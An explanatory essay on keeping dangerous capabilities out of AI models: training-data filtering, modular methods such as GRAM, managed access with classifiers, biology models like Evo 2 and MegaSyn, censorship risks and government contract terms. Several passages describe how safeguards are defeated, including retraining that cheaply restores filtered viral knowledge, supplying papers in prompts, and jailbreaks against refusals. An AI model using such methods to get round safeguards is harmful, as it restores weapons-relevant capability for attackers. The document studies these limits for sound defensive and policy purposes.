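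Users can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by giving it text that contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models, with each question, the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still use the text, even though they lacked the facts themselves. A post-training method that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous topics stopped them from using the text, and combining it with filtering protected against more than either method did alone. But none of the defenses the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. This gap may matter less than it seems when the user has already found the right paper, because the user could also read it, but it matters more when the model has a search tool and can find papers by itself.

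Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of capability than others. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can delete, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator whose training data contained no images that the filter counted as unsafe still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time. Further training on only safe images raised that to 25.3%. Generating images is different from recognising people in them, but this is the nearest evidence to the drone company's problem, and it is less encouraging than the results for text.

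### What a filter misses and what it deletes by mistake

Dangerous documents are rare, so even a filter with low error rates can delete far more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Suppose 0.1% of a collection of 1 billion documents, or 1 million, are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 50,000 in the training data. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999 million, the developer deletes about 50 million harmless documents along with 950,000 dangerous ones, so fewer than 2% of the deleted documents are dangerous.

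The developer can make the filter stricter. If the stricter filter catches 99% of the dangerous documents but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it misses 10,000 dangerous documents and removes about 100 million harmless ones.

Losing so many harmless documents may be tolerable. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a larger share of its collection than the 5% in the first version of this example, without visible harm to general skills, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that standard tests may miss some effects. But the harmless documents removed by a weapons biology filter will probably be mostly on similar subjects, such as vaccine research, so a public health agency could notice damage that a general test would miss. For the most capable models, the 50,000 documents left behind are the bigger worry, because these models may need only a few examples to learn from.

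Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, try to reduce both errors by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. A dangerous sentence often appears in an otherwise harmless document, which a document-level filter must keep or remove in full. In one version of their method, the model still reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. Models of the size they could afford to train are too weak to do anything dangerous, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a related subject.

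Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering the training data worked better as the models grew. With medical tokens blanked out, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents instead reduced performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

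The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how much training it would take to teach it. Rathi and Radford retrained each of their models on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. At the largest size, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model that had undergone unlearning, but the model with whole documents deleted needed only 1.5 times as much. The second result is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported for document filtering. The two studies removed different subjects, compared filtering with different safeguards and stopped retraining at different points, so neither multiple should go into a contract as a general fact.

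Larger models needed less retraining, as a fraction of pretraining compute, to recover the removed subject, whichever method had removed it. This fraction fell faster for unlearning than for filtering, so the gap between them widened. The claim that filtering "gets more effective with scale" therefore does not mean that restoring the capability will always take the same fraction of pretraining compute.

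More recent work suggests that developers can do better than only filtering the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also periodically interrupted pretraining to lower the model's performance on medicine. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea, feeding their models false biology during the last phase of training, but found no convincing improvement over filtering.

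It is hard to judge from outside how commercial developers filter their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data before training, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published and found several mentions of filtering, but no precise account of what the developers had filtered, how much or how successfully. Developers of biological models such as Evo 2 also rely on filtering, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes, but they name what they left out. A funder who accepts "we filtered the data" as proof of removal is usually relying on a claim the developer hasn't backed with evidence.

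### One training run, several versions

With filtering, a developer has to train a separate model for each combination of capabilities it wants to offer. If a hospital should have access to virology capabilities and the public should not, the developer has to train two models. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to produce all the versions in a single training run.

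GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. While the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always changes, but the shared core changes only part of the time, so most of what is specific to virology collects in the module. While it trains on general text, the core changes, and now and then a module is switched on at random so that the core learns to work with or without it. The output of each layer is the sum

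core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x),

where x is the input to the layer, each E is a module and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Setting an m to 0 after training takes the subject away. Four modules give 16 possible combinations.

Roland and colleagues tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language in an 800-million-parameter model. The versions performed about as well as models trained separately on filtered data on the subjects they kept, and about as badly on those they lost. Five separate models would have cost five times as much to train. In further experiments with a single retained subject, virology, the pattern held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

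GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were poor. With labels on only half the data, filtering left the rest of the sensitive text in the training set, and the resulting model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. Developers who cannot find every harmful document might benefit most from GRAM, though the model still knew a good deal about the forbidden subjects.

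There is weaker evidence that a capability stays gone after its module is removed. Roland and colleagues tried to restore each removed subject with about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. An unlearned model mostly recovered and GRAM did not, but the researchers expect that an attacker with more resources could partly restore the subjects. They also have not tested whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial model goes through.

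With GRAM, though, the developer can claim only to have withheld a capability, not removed it. Even if it deletes a module before handing over the weights, it can keep a copy and easily restore the capability, so it cannot truthfully tell a ministry that doing so would take a new round of training.

### A test for frontier models

None of these experiments used a model near the size of the leading commercial ones. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call careful curation of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, but this doesn't establish how long it would last in a frontier model. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend reverses at some size, because a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that filtering misses, or from examples in a prompt.

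A convincing test would need two frontier models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Independent testers would receive the weights of both and retrain the filtered model on a budget that rises in stages, recording how much money, data and expertise it took to match the unfiltered one. They would have to measure performance on realistic tasks, since models can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. They should also repeat the test with a search tool attached, and after the kind of harmless retraining customers do.

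The cost of restoring a removed capability would need to be compared with the cost of building a model that has it. If the two are nearly equal, the removal has lasted for a funder's purposes. If restoring it takes only a few days on rented chips, the developer has gained only a short delay, at least against anyone who has suitable data. In either case, an attacker need not spend more than it costs to get the same capability elsewhere. That cost may be low, since Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put openly available models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Even a well-run test gives only a minimum for the damage an attacker could do, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Someone would have to repeat the test as attack methods improve.

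Training a second frontier model for comparison would cost as much as training the first. Testers could instead train matched pairs at several smaller sizes, still well above 7 billion parameters, the largest size in the published work, and see whether the missing capability becomes harder or easier to recover as size increases. They might also compare two copies of a GRAM model, one with the module on and one with it off, if the separation is as clean at larger sizes as it was at 5 billion parameters. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list deliberate retraining for harm among the tests that should come before an open release. A defence ministry or research council that pays for a model could ask for the same test before it accepts delivery.

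### Cyber skill and managed access

The ability to break into computers is a poor candidate for removal because a model gets most of it from ordinary programming, which makes up a large part of the training data and of what customers pay for. A model that can read a large program, work out how it handles unusual input and find the programmer's mistake can help repair the mistake or exploit it. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous sits in a much smaller literature, and a model can be useful to most biologists without it. Vaccine research and weapons research also share knowledge, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that filtering the training data would do less harm to a model's usefulness in biology than in programming.

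Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity research papers in one of their modules, but general program code stayed in the core. They measured how well each version of the model predicted the text of such papers. A customer cannot tell from this measure whether the model has become any worse at finding flaws in software.

Developers have turned to managed access instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic released one model under two names in June 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5, but classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and an older, weaker model answers the requests they flag. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and was first released through Project Glasswing to a small group of people who defend computer systems or run infrastructure. The programme had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according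 to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards generally.

The successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September under the same arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with them, shows how hard it is to separate dangerous cyber requests from harmless ones. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, because defenders routinely need this, but the classifiers still block other cyber requests. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will also block some harmless work, and says it chose a wide margin because the model's cyber skills had grown.

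Vetted users with access to the full capability had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by June, according to Jacobs, in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Other users face some drawbacks. Anthropic put the share of sessions that trigger a Fable 5 safeguard at under 5%, but the software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reads the company's own benchmark table as showing that Fable 5.1 lost about 5 points to its cyber safeguards on a test with no cyber tasks. Anyone who uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also let Anthropic keep data for 30 days so that it can detect new attacks. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* points out that regulated industries need to be able to opt out of such retention, as paying users of earlier Claude models could.

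Chris Boehm, a technology executive at the security company Zero Networks, made a more basic complaint to Help Net Security when Fable 5 came out. He said a capability that only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle", and that defenders will keep pace with attackers only when everyone can check their own code. He has a point about small hospitals and town councils, which are unlikely to be vetted partners. Fable 5.1 partly addresses his complaint by letting all users search source code for flaws.

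Managed access leaves the capability in the model, so it lasts only as long as the developer keeps the weights secret, vets its users well and maintains its classifiers. But the developer can cut off a customer who turns out to be an attacker, or open the capability to everyone once defenders have caught up. Managed access won't work for the drone if it has to carry its weights on board. It also leaves open who decides, since somebody has to choose the vetted users. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic chooses them in collaboration with the US government, which works as long as the two agree.

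### The same methods in a censor's hands

A method that keeps weapons knowledge out of a model can also keep out any other knowledge. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who work on safeguards are unintentionally building tools for censorship, and they give an example for almost every method described above. Chinese developers reportedly use keyword lists to filter politically "problematic" material out of training data, much like the first stage in *Deep Ignorance*. China's internet regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists have watched a Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because an output filter had caught it.

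The objection is strongest against filtering, the most durable method. Ball and Hackemann rank filtering as the deepest intervention, post-training as shallower and controls on a running system as superficial. A citizen who wants to know about the Tiananmen Square massacre can sometimes get round a refusal with a jailbreak. Ball and Hackemann mention the libertarian view that jailbreaks are therefore a kind of insurance for freedom, like software for getting past internet censorship. But a jailbreak cannot reveal information about the massacre that the model never learned. Censorship can also affect models beyond the censor's own, because foreign developers train on the same censored web pages. Western models have shown signs of self-censorship when users write to them in simplified Chinese.

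Ball and Hackemann do not want the research to stop, since models without safeguards also do serious harm. They answer their own objection by calling for independent audits, public tests that reveal what a model suppresses, and enough competing models that no single developer or state controls what people can find out. They also correctly note the reply that governments can censor in other ways, such as by banning foreign models. Filtering is the most expensive of the methods because it requires training a model from scratch, but a government that funds the training anyway, under a contract or a grant, already pays for that.

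The objection therefore applies most directly to contracted development. An agency that can require its supplier to leave out virology can also require it to leave out reports that embarrass the agency, and outsiders would see the same thing in both cases, a model that lacks some knowledge. The difference is the choice of subject, which outsiders can judge only if the developer states what its filter targets, how much it deleted and how often it was wrong. The developer can publish this without spreading the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, released their models and filtering code but withheld their dataset of filtered text.

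## Publicly funded biology models and the review of dual-use research

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, stated that they had filtered out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built the model with the chip maker NVIDIA and researchers from several universities. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter in DNA sequences, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers can use it to write new stretches of DNA or to estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease.

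### Who decided what Evo 2 would not learn

The developers chose the exclusion themselves. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they planned to release the model's weights, code and training data publicly, and did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They had made the same exclusion in an earlier model, Evo 1. They also cite voluntary commitments on AI and biological design from 2024.

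After Evo 1 came out, a group of experts warned in the journal *Science* that open biological models could lead to accidents or misuse. The Evo 2 team then brought in three people who had signed the warning, Jaspreet Pannu, Madelena Ng and Tina Hernandez-Boussard. They and one other author of the Evo 2 paper carried out its safety, security and ethics investigation. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) also credits Hernandez-Boussard's laboratory at Stanford with helping the team develop and release the model responsibly.

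Asking critics for help is a good way to find problems, but nothing in the published account suggests that these critics could have stopped the release. As authors, they also shared the credit for the model. This doesn't seem to have kept them from criticizing it, since Pannu and Hernandez-Boussard later helped write one of the studies that exposed the weakness of the exclusion.

Very little public money went into Evo 2. The only public source in the paper's acknowledgements is the US National Science Foundation, which gave graduate fellowships to three of the authors. The rest came from Arc, Stanford, foundations and private donors. The team trained the model for several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA chips through NVIDIA's cloud service. Evo 2 therefore had no government customer who might have wanted the missing viruses, and no public funder had enough at stake to insist on leaving them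 out.

The exclusion worked as the developers intended in the model as released. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the next letter in the excluded genomes, and its estimates of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it generate proteins of dangerous human viruses, the results were effectively random. The training data still included viruses that infect bacteria, which proved useful. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from March 2026, reports that 16 of 285 bacterial viruses designed with the model worked in the laboratory, a possible step towards treating antibiotic-resistant infections.

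Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo the exclusion. By the time of the update, users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from one website alone, so Arc could not take them back.

### Two tests of the exclusion

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained a smaller version of Evo 2 on some of the viruses that its developers had left out of its training data. Its predictions for those viruses improved greatly. On similar viruses held back from the retraining, it did slightly better than a control copy retrained on viruses that infect bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a separate task involving a virus that neither copy had seen, the retrained model did somewhat better than chance and much worse than an existing tool built for the purpose.

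That is a partial recovery at most, although the researchers had limited computing power and think their results may understate what is possible. They tested only the model's predictions and did not use it to design anything. They also withheld their code and some details of their method.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson were more critical of the filter. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, they report that retraining restored some of the missing ability quickly and at little cost. They also found traces of relevant knowledge in the model before any retraining. But its predictions about mutations remained weak, with a correlation of about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. They consider this far too low for reliable misuse.

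Neither group could compare the retrained model with an unfiltered Evo 2, because nobody had trained one. A weak score after retraining might mean that filtering had lastingly reduced the model's ability, or that this kind of model does poorly at the task even with all the data. In the second case, retraining had restored nearly all the ability that filtering had removed. To distinguish the two, someone had to train the same model twice, once with the excluded viral data and once without it.

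### Filtered and unfiltered protein models

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions applied pretraining data filtering to models of proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most of a cell's functions. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they report training ESM-2, an established design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn by filling in hidden parts of a protein.

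The researchers compared an unfiltered model with four filters of decreasing breadth:

| Filter | What it removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Widest | All viral proteins, and close relatives of them in other organisms |
| Second | All viral proteins |
| Third | Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| Narrowest | Proteins of viruses that infect humans |

They trained the largest model with only the two widest filters. The third filter resembles the one that Arc chose for Evo 2.

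Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. The damage grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for mutations in other proteins. The 36% figure is imprecise because there were only 31 sets of viral measurements, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 60%.

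The results for the 650-million-parameter model are somewhat encouraging for a developer who wants to delete as little as possible. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but reduced performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. A narrow filter also mainly affected the families of viruses it had removed. Developers should therefore be able to leave out some viruses without making a model useless for the rest, although the extra effect of a wide filter increased with model size.

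The durability results were much less encouraging. Retraining on the deleted proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. Retraining the largest model, the most expensive case, took only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. It also made that model slightly worse at other proteins.

Larger models cost more to restore. Even a hundredfold increase would bring the cost to only about $8,000, which most laboratories could afford, though the researchers suggest that it might eventually become a serious obstacle. The larger protein models also needed more retraining as a share of their original training, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for language models. The protein researchers explain that filtering had set the larger models back further.

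The study has important limits. The researchers trained each model only once, used a single design, ESM-2, and stopped training earlier than its original developers had. ESM-2 is also relatively poor at viral proteins to begin with. A better score on these tests does not show that someone could do more harm with the model, because nobody has yet worked out how the scores relate to biological risk.

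The low price does not include the cost of finding suitable data. Finding it was the main difficulty for an attacker of the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, but most of the relevant protein data is already in public databases, so an attacker would avoid most of that cost. The two results are compatible if a filter lasts because the deleted material is scarce. Arc removed viral genomes that anyone could download, so its filter offered little protection against a user who knew how to retrain the model.

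Unlike Evo 2, this study relied on a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs with UK government funding. The researchers decided not to release their models, the deleted data or the retraining code, because publishing these would have made misuse easier. Several of them work for a government institute, so the interests of developer and funder presumably coincided.

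### MegaSyn and the limits of leaving things out

In an older case, the developer could not sensibly remove the capability. In 2021, Spiez Laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-design company in North Carolina, to speak at a conference on new technology and weapons control. The laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, asked how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described what happened next in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022).

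The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules that might make good drugs, and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. For the conference, the staff had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

The company did not make any of them. A prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and anyone with a promising design still needs the ingredients, equipment and skill to produce it. But generating the designs took the staff very little effort, and they had worked on drug discovery for years without seriously considering that their software could do this.

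They published an account of the exercise but left out the new molecules. They also suggested a form of managed access, in which developers offer such models through a controlled online service and give out code and data only on request. They acknowledged how little this could achieve, writing that "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

The article does not mention an ethics board or government reviewer approving its contents. Two of its four authors came from outside the company: Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. As with Evo 2, outside experts influenced the decision by joining the project, and the developer did not have to consult them. The article acknowledges support from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for the company's machine-learning software, so a public funder could have asked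 questions. But the NIH had paid for work on drugs and would have had little reason to expect this result.

The ability to predict toxicity, like cyber skill, is a poor candidate for removal because drug designers need it to tell which molecules will poison patients. Software without it would be more dangerous for ordinary users. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could only withhold the results and control who used the software.

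### What US reviewers can and cannot stop

US policy on dual-use research of concern gives reviewers the power that the outside experts lacked in both cases, but it mainly covers laboratory work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a new version in May 2024 that combined earlier rules. It took effect on 6 May 2025 and covers two categories of federally funded research.

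The first category covers work with listed pathogens and toxins that could reasonably be expected to produce one of several worrying results, such as making a pathogen harder to treat. The work must also be open to misuse that would do serious harm. The second category covers work that might create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that has become more dangerous and could spread widely among people.

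The scientist who leads the project first checks whether the proposal falls into either category, and has to keep checking as the work proceeds, since experiments don't always go as planned. A review committee at their institution then assesses the project. If the committee agrees that the policy applies, the institution has to weigh the risks and benefits and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency must approve this plan before the work goes ahead. Projects in the second category also need a review by the government department that would fund them.

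At this point the agency can ask for a different experiment, stricter safety measures or regular reports, or it can refuse to pay. It can also suspend or end the grant if an institution breaks the rules. The weak point is the first step, because a scientist who wants the money has to recognise the danger and report it. The MegaSyn team's account shows that capable people can overlook a possible misuse of their own work for years.

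Computer models largely fall outside these requirements. The 2024 policy encourages, but doesn't require, institutions to oversee purely computational research that could lead to models for designing dangerous pathogens or toxins. Training a model on viral genomes involves no work with a live virus, so Arc would have faced no compulsory review under this policy even if it had kept every viral genome in the training data. MegaSyn was further outside the policy, which covers pathogens and biological toxins but not most synthetic chemicals.

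On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, in countries such as China and in others without adequate oversight. It also suspended federal funding for such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. An institution that breaks the rules can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years.

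The order gave the White House office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new version. The order did not repeal the 2024 policy, which applies until it is replaced. For a grant awarded in late 2026, the award terms determine which version applies and whether the agency has added its own duties. The order defines dangerous research as work on an infectious agent or toxin, so the definition does not obviously cover a model either.

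Even without a new policy, an agency that funds a biological model could require the developer to filter its training data or have the finished model independently tested. A public computing centre could set the same conditions for its users. This would give an outsider a say before training begins. But the conditions would apply only to developers who need public support, and Evo 2 shows that a large model can be built without much public support.

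### Whether exclusion harms vaccine research

The best argument for leaving viruses out of the training data is that it takes the developer little effort and affects every copy of the model from the start. Most people who downloaded Evo 2 will never retrain it. A filter prevents them from producing something dangerous by accident, and means anyone who wants the capability has to take deliberate steps to get it.

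Black and colleagues add a reason to worry about even weak models. Many people can die if a vaccine fails, whereas an attacker whose design fails may be able to try another. A model that is right only occasionally may therefore be of some use to an attacker even if it is of little use to a vaccine developer. This is a fair warning against relying on average scores, though every failed attempt takes the attacker time and laboratory work.

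Scientists who object to exclusion can point out that knowledge of viruses also protects people from them. Vaccine designers need to know which parts of a virus the immune system will recognise. People who track outbreaks want to predict which mutations will help a virus spread or escape existing immunity. Black and colleagues accept that limiting the models could slow this work, particularly in a pandemic, when speed matters most.

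Arc's exclusion is also much wider than its stated aim of preventing the design of dangerous human viruses. It removed crop and livestock viruses, as well as harmless viruses used to deliver gene therapies. There is a case for this breadth, since human epidemics often begin with an animal virus. But a plant scientist could reasonably ask why crop viruses had to be excluded, especially as the protein study suggests that a narrower filter can have much of the same effect.

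Two findings make the objection less serious for now. First, Black and colleagues cite evidence that specialised tools often outperform large general models on virus-related tasks, so a vaccine laboratory may lose little if Evo 2 cannot do them. Second, if restoring the missing knowledge costs less than $80, a laboratory with the right staff can restore it too. Both points also weaken the case for excluding the data, because an attacker can use the specialised tool or pay the $80. As long as the data is public, filtering may have fairly little effect on either group.

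This is why some researchers want to control the data itself. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for treating certain biological data much like sensitive health records. The framework would cover a narrow range of newly produced data that could give a model dangerous abilities, and leave most biological data open. It can do little about data already on the open web, which, as Axios notes, nobody can recall.

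The protein study offers some support for withholding data. Its models became good at predicting proteins in a family of viruses only when they had data from that family. If that is true more generally, withholding new data on a dangerous virus would limit what a model could learn about it. The researchers conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

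But data controls would make the objection from vaccine research much stronger. A laboratory that could no longer download the data would have to apply for access instead of restoring the capability for $80. In January 2020, scientists put the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine developers began work within days. An approval process that took weeks would have caused a harmful delay. Researchers in poorer countries might also find it harder to pass the checks, although they often see an outbreak first.

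Public funders have more influence over the data than they had over Evo 2, because they pay for much of the research that produces it. They mostly use this influence to promote openness. The NIH, for instance, expects researchers to plan how they will share their data. It would have to make an exception for the most dangerous material, and someone would have to decide what the exception covers. Axios contrasts the researchers' proposal with the Trump administration's "move fast" approach to AI, which includes the Genesis Mission, a programme to train scientific models on the government's own data. A government that wants to train models on its data quickly has a reason to keep such exceptions few.

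Better evidence could settle much of this disagreement. To measure what scientists lose when a model excludes the viruses, researchers could have vaccine and surveillance teams compare a filtered model, an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and the best specialised tools on problems from past outbreaks whose answers are known but were not in the training data. If the unfiltered model gave better answers or saved a good deal of time, the scientists' objection would be right. A general model could leave out the viruses with little loss if the specialised tools did as well as the unfiltered model.

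Measuring the benefit is harder, because nobody should test a weapon. Black and colleagues propose "rule-out" evaluations, which would aim to show with enough confidence that a model cannot do a particular kind of harm. Vetted testers could run these on safe substitutes for dangerous pathogens and compare the model with public tools. They would also need to retrain the model on data that an outsider could realistically obtain. If the unfiltered model gave the testers no advantage over public tools, there would be little reason to exclude the viruses. If it helped both the vaccine teams and the testers, it would be better to train it with the viruses and give it only to vetted laboratories, provided that someone could approve them quickly enough in an outbreak.

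## What contract terms can restrict

A use clause is a customer's written promise about what it will do with a system. A developer will want one from a vetted laboratory that receives the full version of a biology model, and the drone company would want one from a defence ministry. The clause's value depends on what it permits, who interprets it, how anyone would discover a breach and what the developer could do about one.

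### How a use clause works

The wording of a licence determines whether uses that nobody foresaw are allowed. If the company licenses its software "for search and rescue", the ministry may not use it for anything else, even something as harmless as counting deer. If the company licenses it "for any lawful purpose except guiding weapons", the ministry may put it to any other lawful use, even if the company failed to foresee it. Watching a border would break the first licence but not the second. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly list every good use in advance, so it will normally choose the second form and try to foresee the bad uses.

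Someone then has to apply the contract's wording to a real case. An operator who reads a person's position off the screen and radios it to an artillery battery has arguably not used the software to guide a weapon. A court might eventually rule on this, but the ministry's lawyers will decide first, and the operator will act on their answer. The company could ask that doubtful uses require its written consent, but that comes close to what Hegseth called a veto.

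The developer also has to find out about a breach. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can look for forbidden uses, as long as the contract lets it examine the customer's requests. If it has handed over the weights, it depends on journalists, whistleblowers or the customer to reveal a breach.

Legal remedies are poorly suited to this kind of breach. As Tillipman explained in *Lawfare*, a contractor under the ordinary US procurement rules generally has to keep working during a dispute and seek relief afterwards, usually money, under the Contract Disputes Act. If a ministry used rescue software to aim a missile, the company would lose very little money, and the people targeted would have no rights under the contract. Unlike ordinary customers, the government can also end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work.

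A developer may also have the right to terminate the contract, but termination only prevents future uses, and may not prevent even those if the customer depends heavily on the system. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

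### How the form of the contract changes the developer's position

Procurement law has long faced the question of whether a supplier may restrict what the government does with a product. Tillipman (2026) points out in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* that contractors routinely impose such limits. How far the limits can go depends on the purchasing method, the type of contract and what the parties negotiate.

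| Form | Where the use limits come from | How a dispute proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial licence | The developer's customary terms, including its acceptable use policy, unless it agrees to wider rights | Under the ordinary procurement rules |
| Negotiated procurement contract | Terms written for this purchase, with the most room for the agency to set its own | Under the ordinary procurement rules |
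| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the two sides agree | Under whatever process the two sides agreed, within federal law |

The commercial licence gives the developer the best starting position, because the agency has to ask for more than other customers get and may have to pay extra. An agency can also be bound by restrictions that none of its own officials negotiated. If it buys an AI feature for its existing office software, the terms of the existing agreement usually apply, and changing them means renegotiating the whole agreement. If it orders through a government-wide schedule, it gets the terms in the master agreement and has little authority to change them.

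A negotiated contract lets the agency ask for exactly the rights it wants, but it takes longer, and agencies in a hurry to buy AI often avoid it.

An other transaction agreement has no default terms favoring either side, so its terms depend on who needs the deal more. In 2025 the Defense Department used such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. These companies had other customers, so they were able to bargain. The drone company may have only one likely buyer for its military version. It would also have to negotiate a dispute procedure, since the Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements.

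When a developer sells through an integrator, as Anthropic did when Claude reached classified networks inside a Palantir system, its contract is with the integrator, which has a separate contract with the government. If the drone company forbids weapon use in its licence to the firm that assembles the aircraft, that term does not bind the ministry. The company has to require the firm to put the same term in its own contract with the ministry, a requirement lawyers call a flow-down.

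In her Washington Technology article, Tillipman argues that quick purchases on commercial terms make it hard for agencies to obtain audit rights, data protections and information about how a system works. She considers this a more serious failure than the one the Anthropic dispute made famous. An agency with no right to information may never learn that a developer has left something out.

### "Any lawful use" at the Pentagon

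In the Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services. The order bound the department's staff, but a supplier had to follow it only after agreeing to the new language, so the department needed Anthropic's consent.

A clause that lets a customer use software for every lawful purpose removes the developer's own exceptions, but it does not oblige the developer to supply anything new. For example, a ministry with this clause in its contract for drone software has no right, from the clause alone, to a tracker that the company never delivered. A developer could therefore remove a capability and still sign the clause, as long as the specification did not call for that capability.

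The memorandum goes further by calling for models free from usage policies. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. That reading is reasonable, since a refusal by the model affects an officer in much the same way whichever of the two caused it.

Other parts of the memorandum weaken a supplier's bargaining position less directly. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases. That leaves little time to negotiate limits on a model with new abilities. He also told programme managers to insist on systems whose parts another firm can replace without the main contractor's help. This is sensible engineering and keeps the department from being locked in to one company, but it also weakens a developer's threat to withdraw over a breach.

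On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies would deploy their technology on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was not among them.

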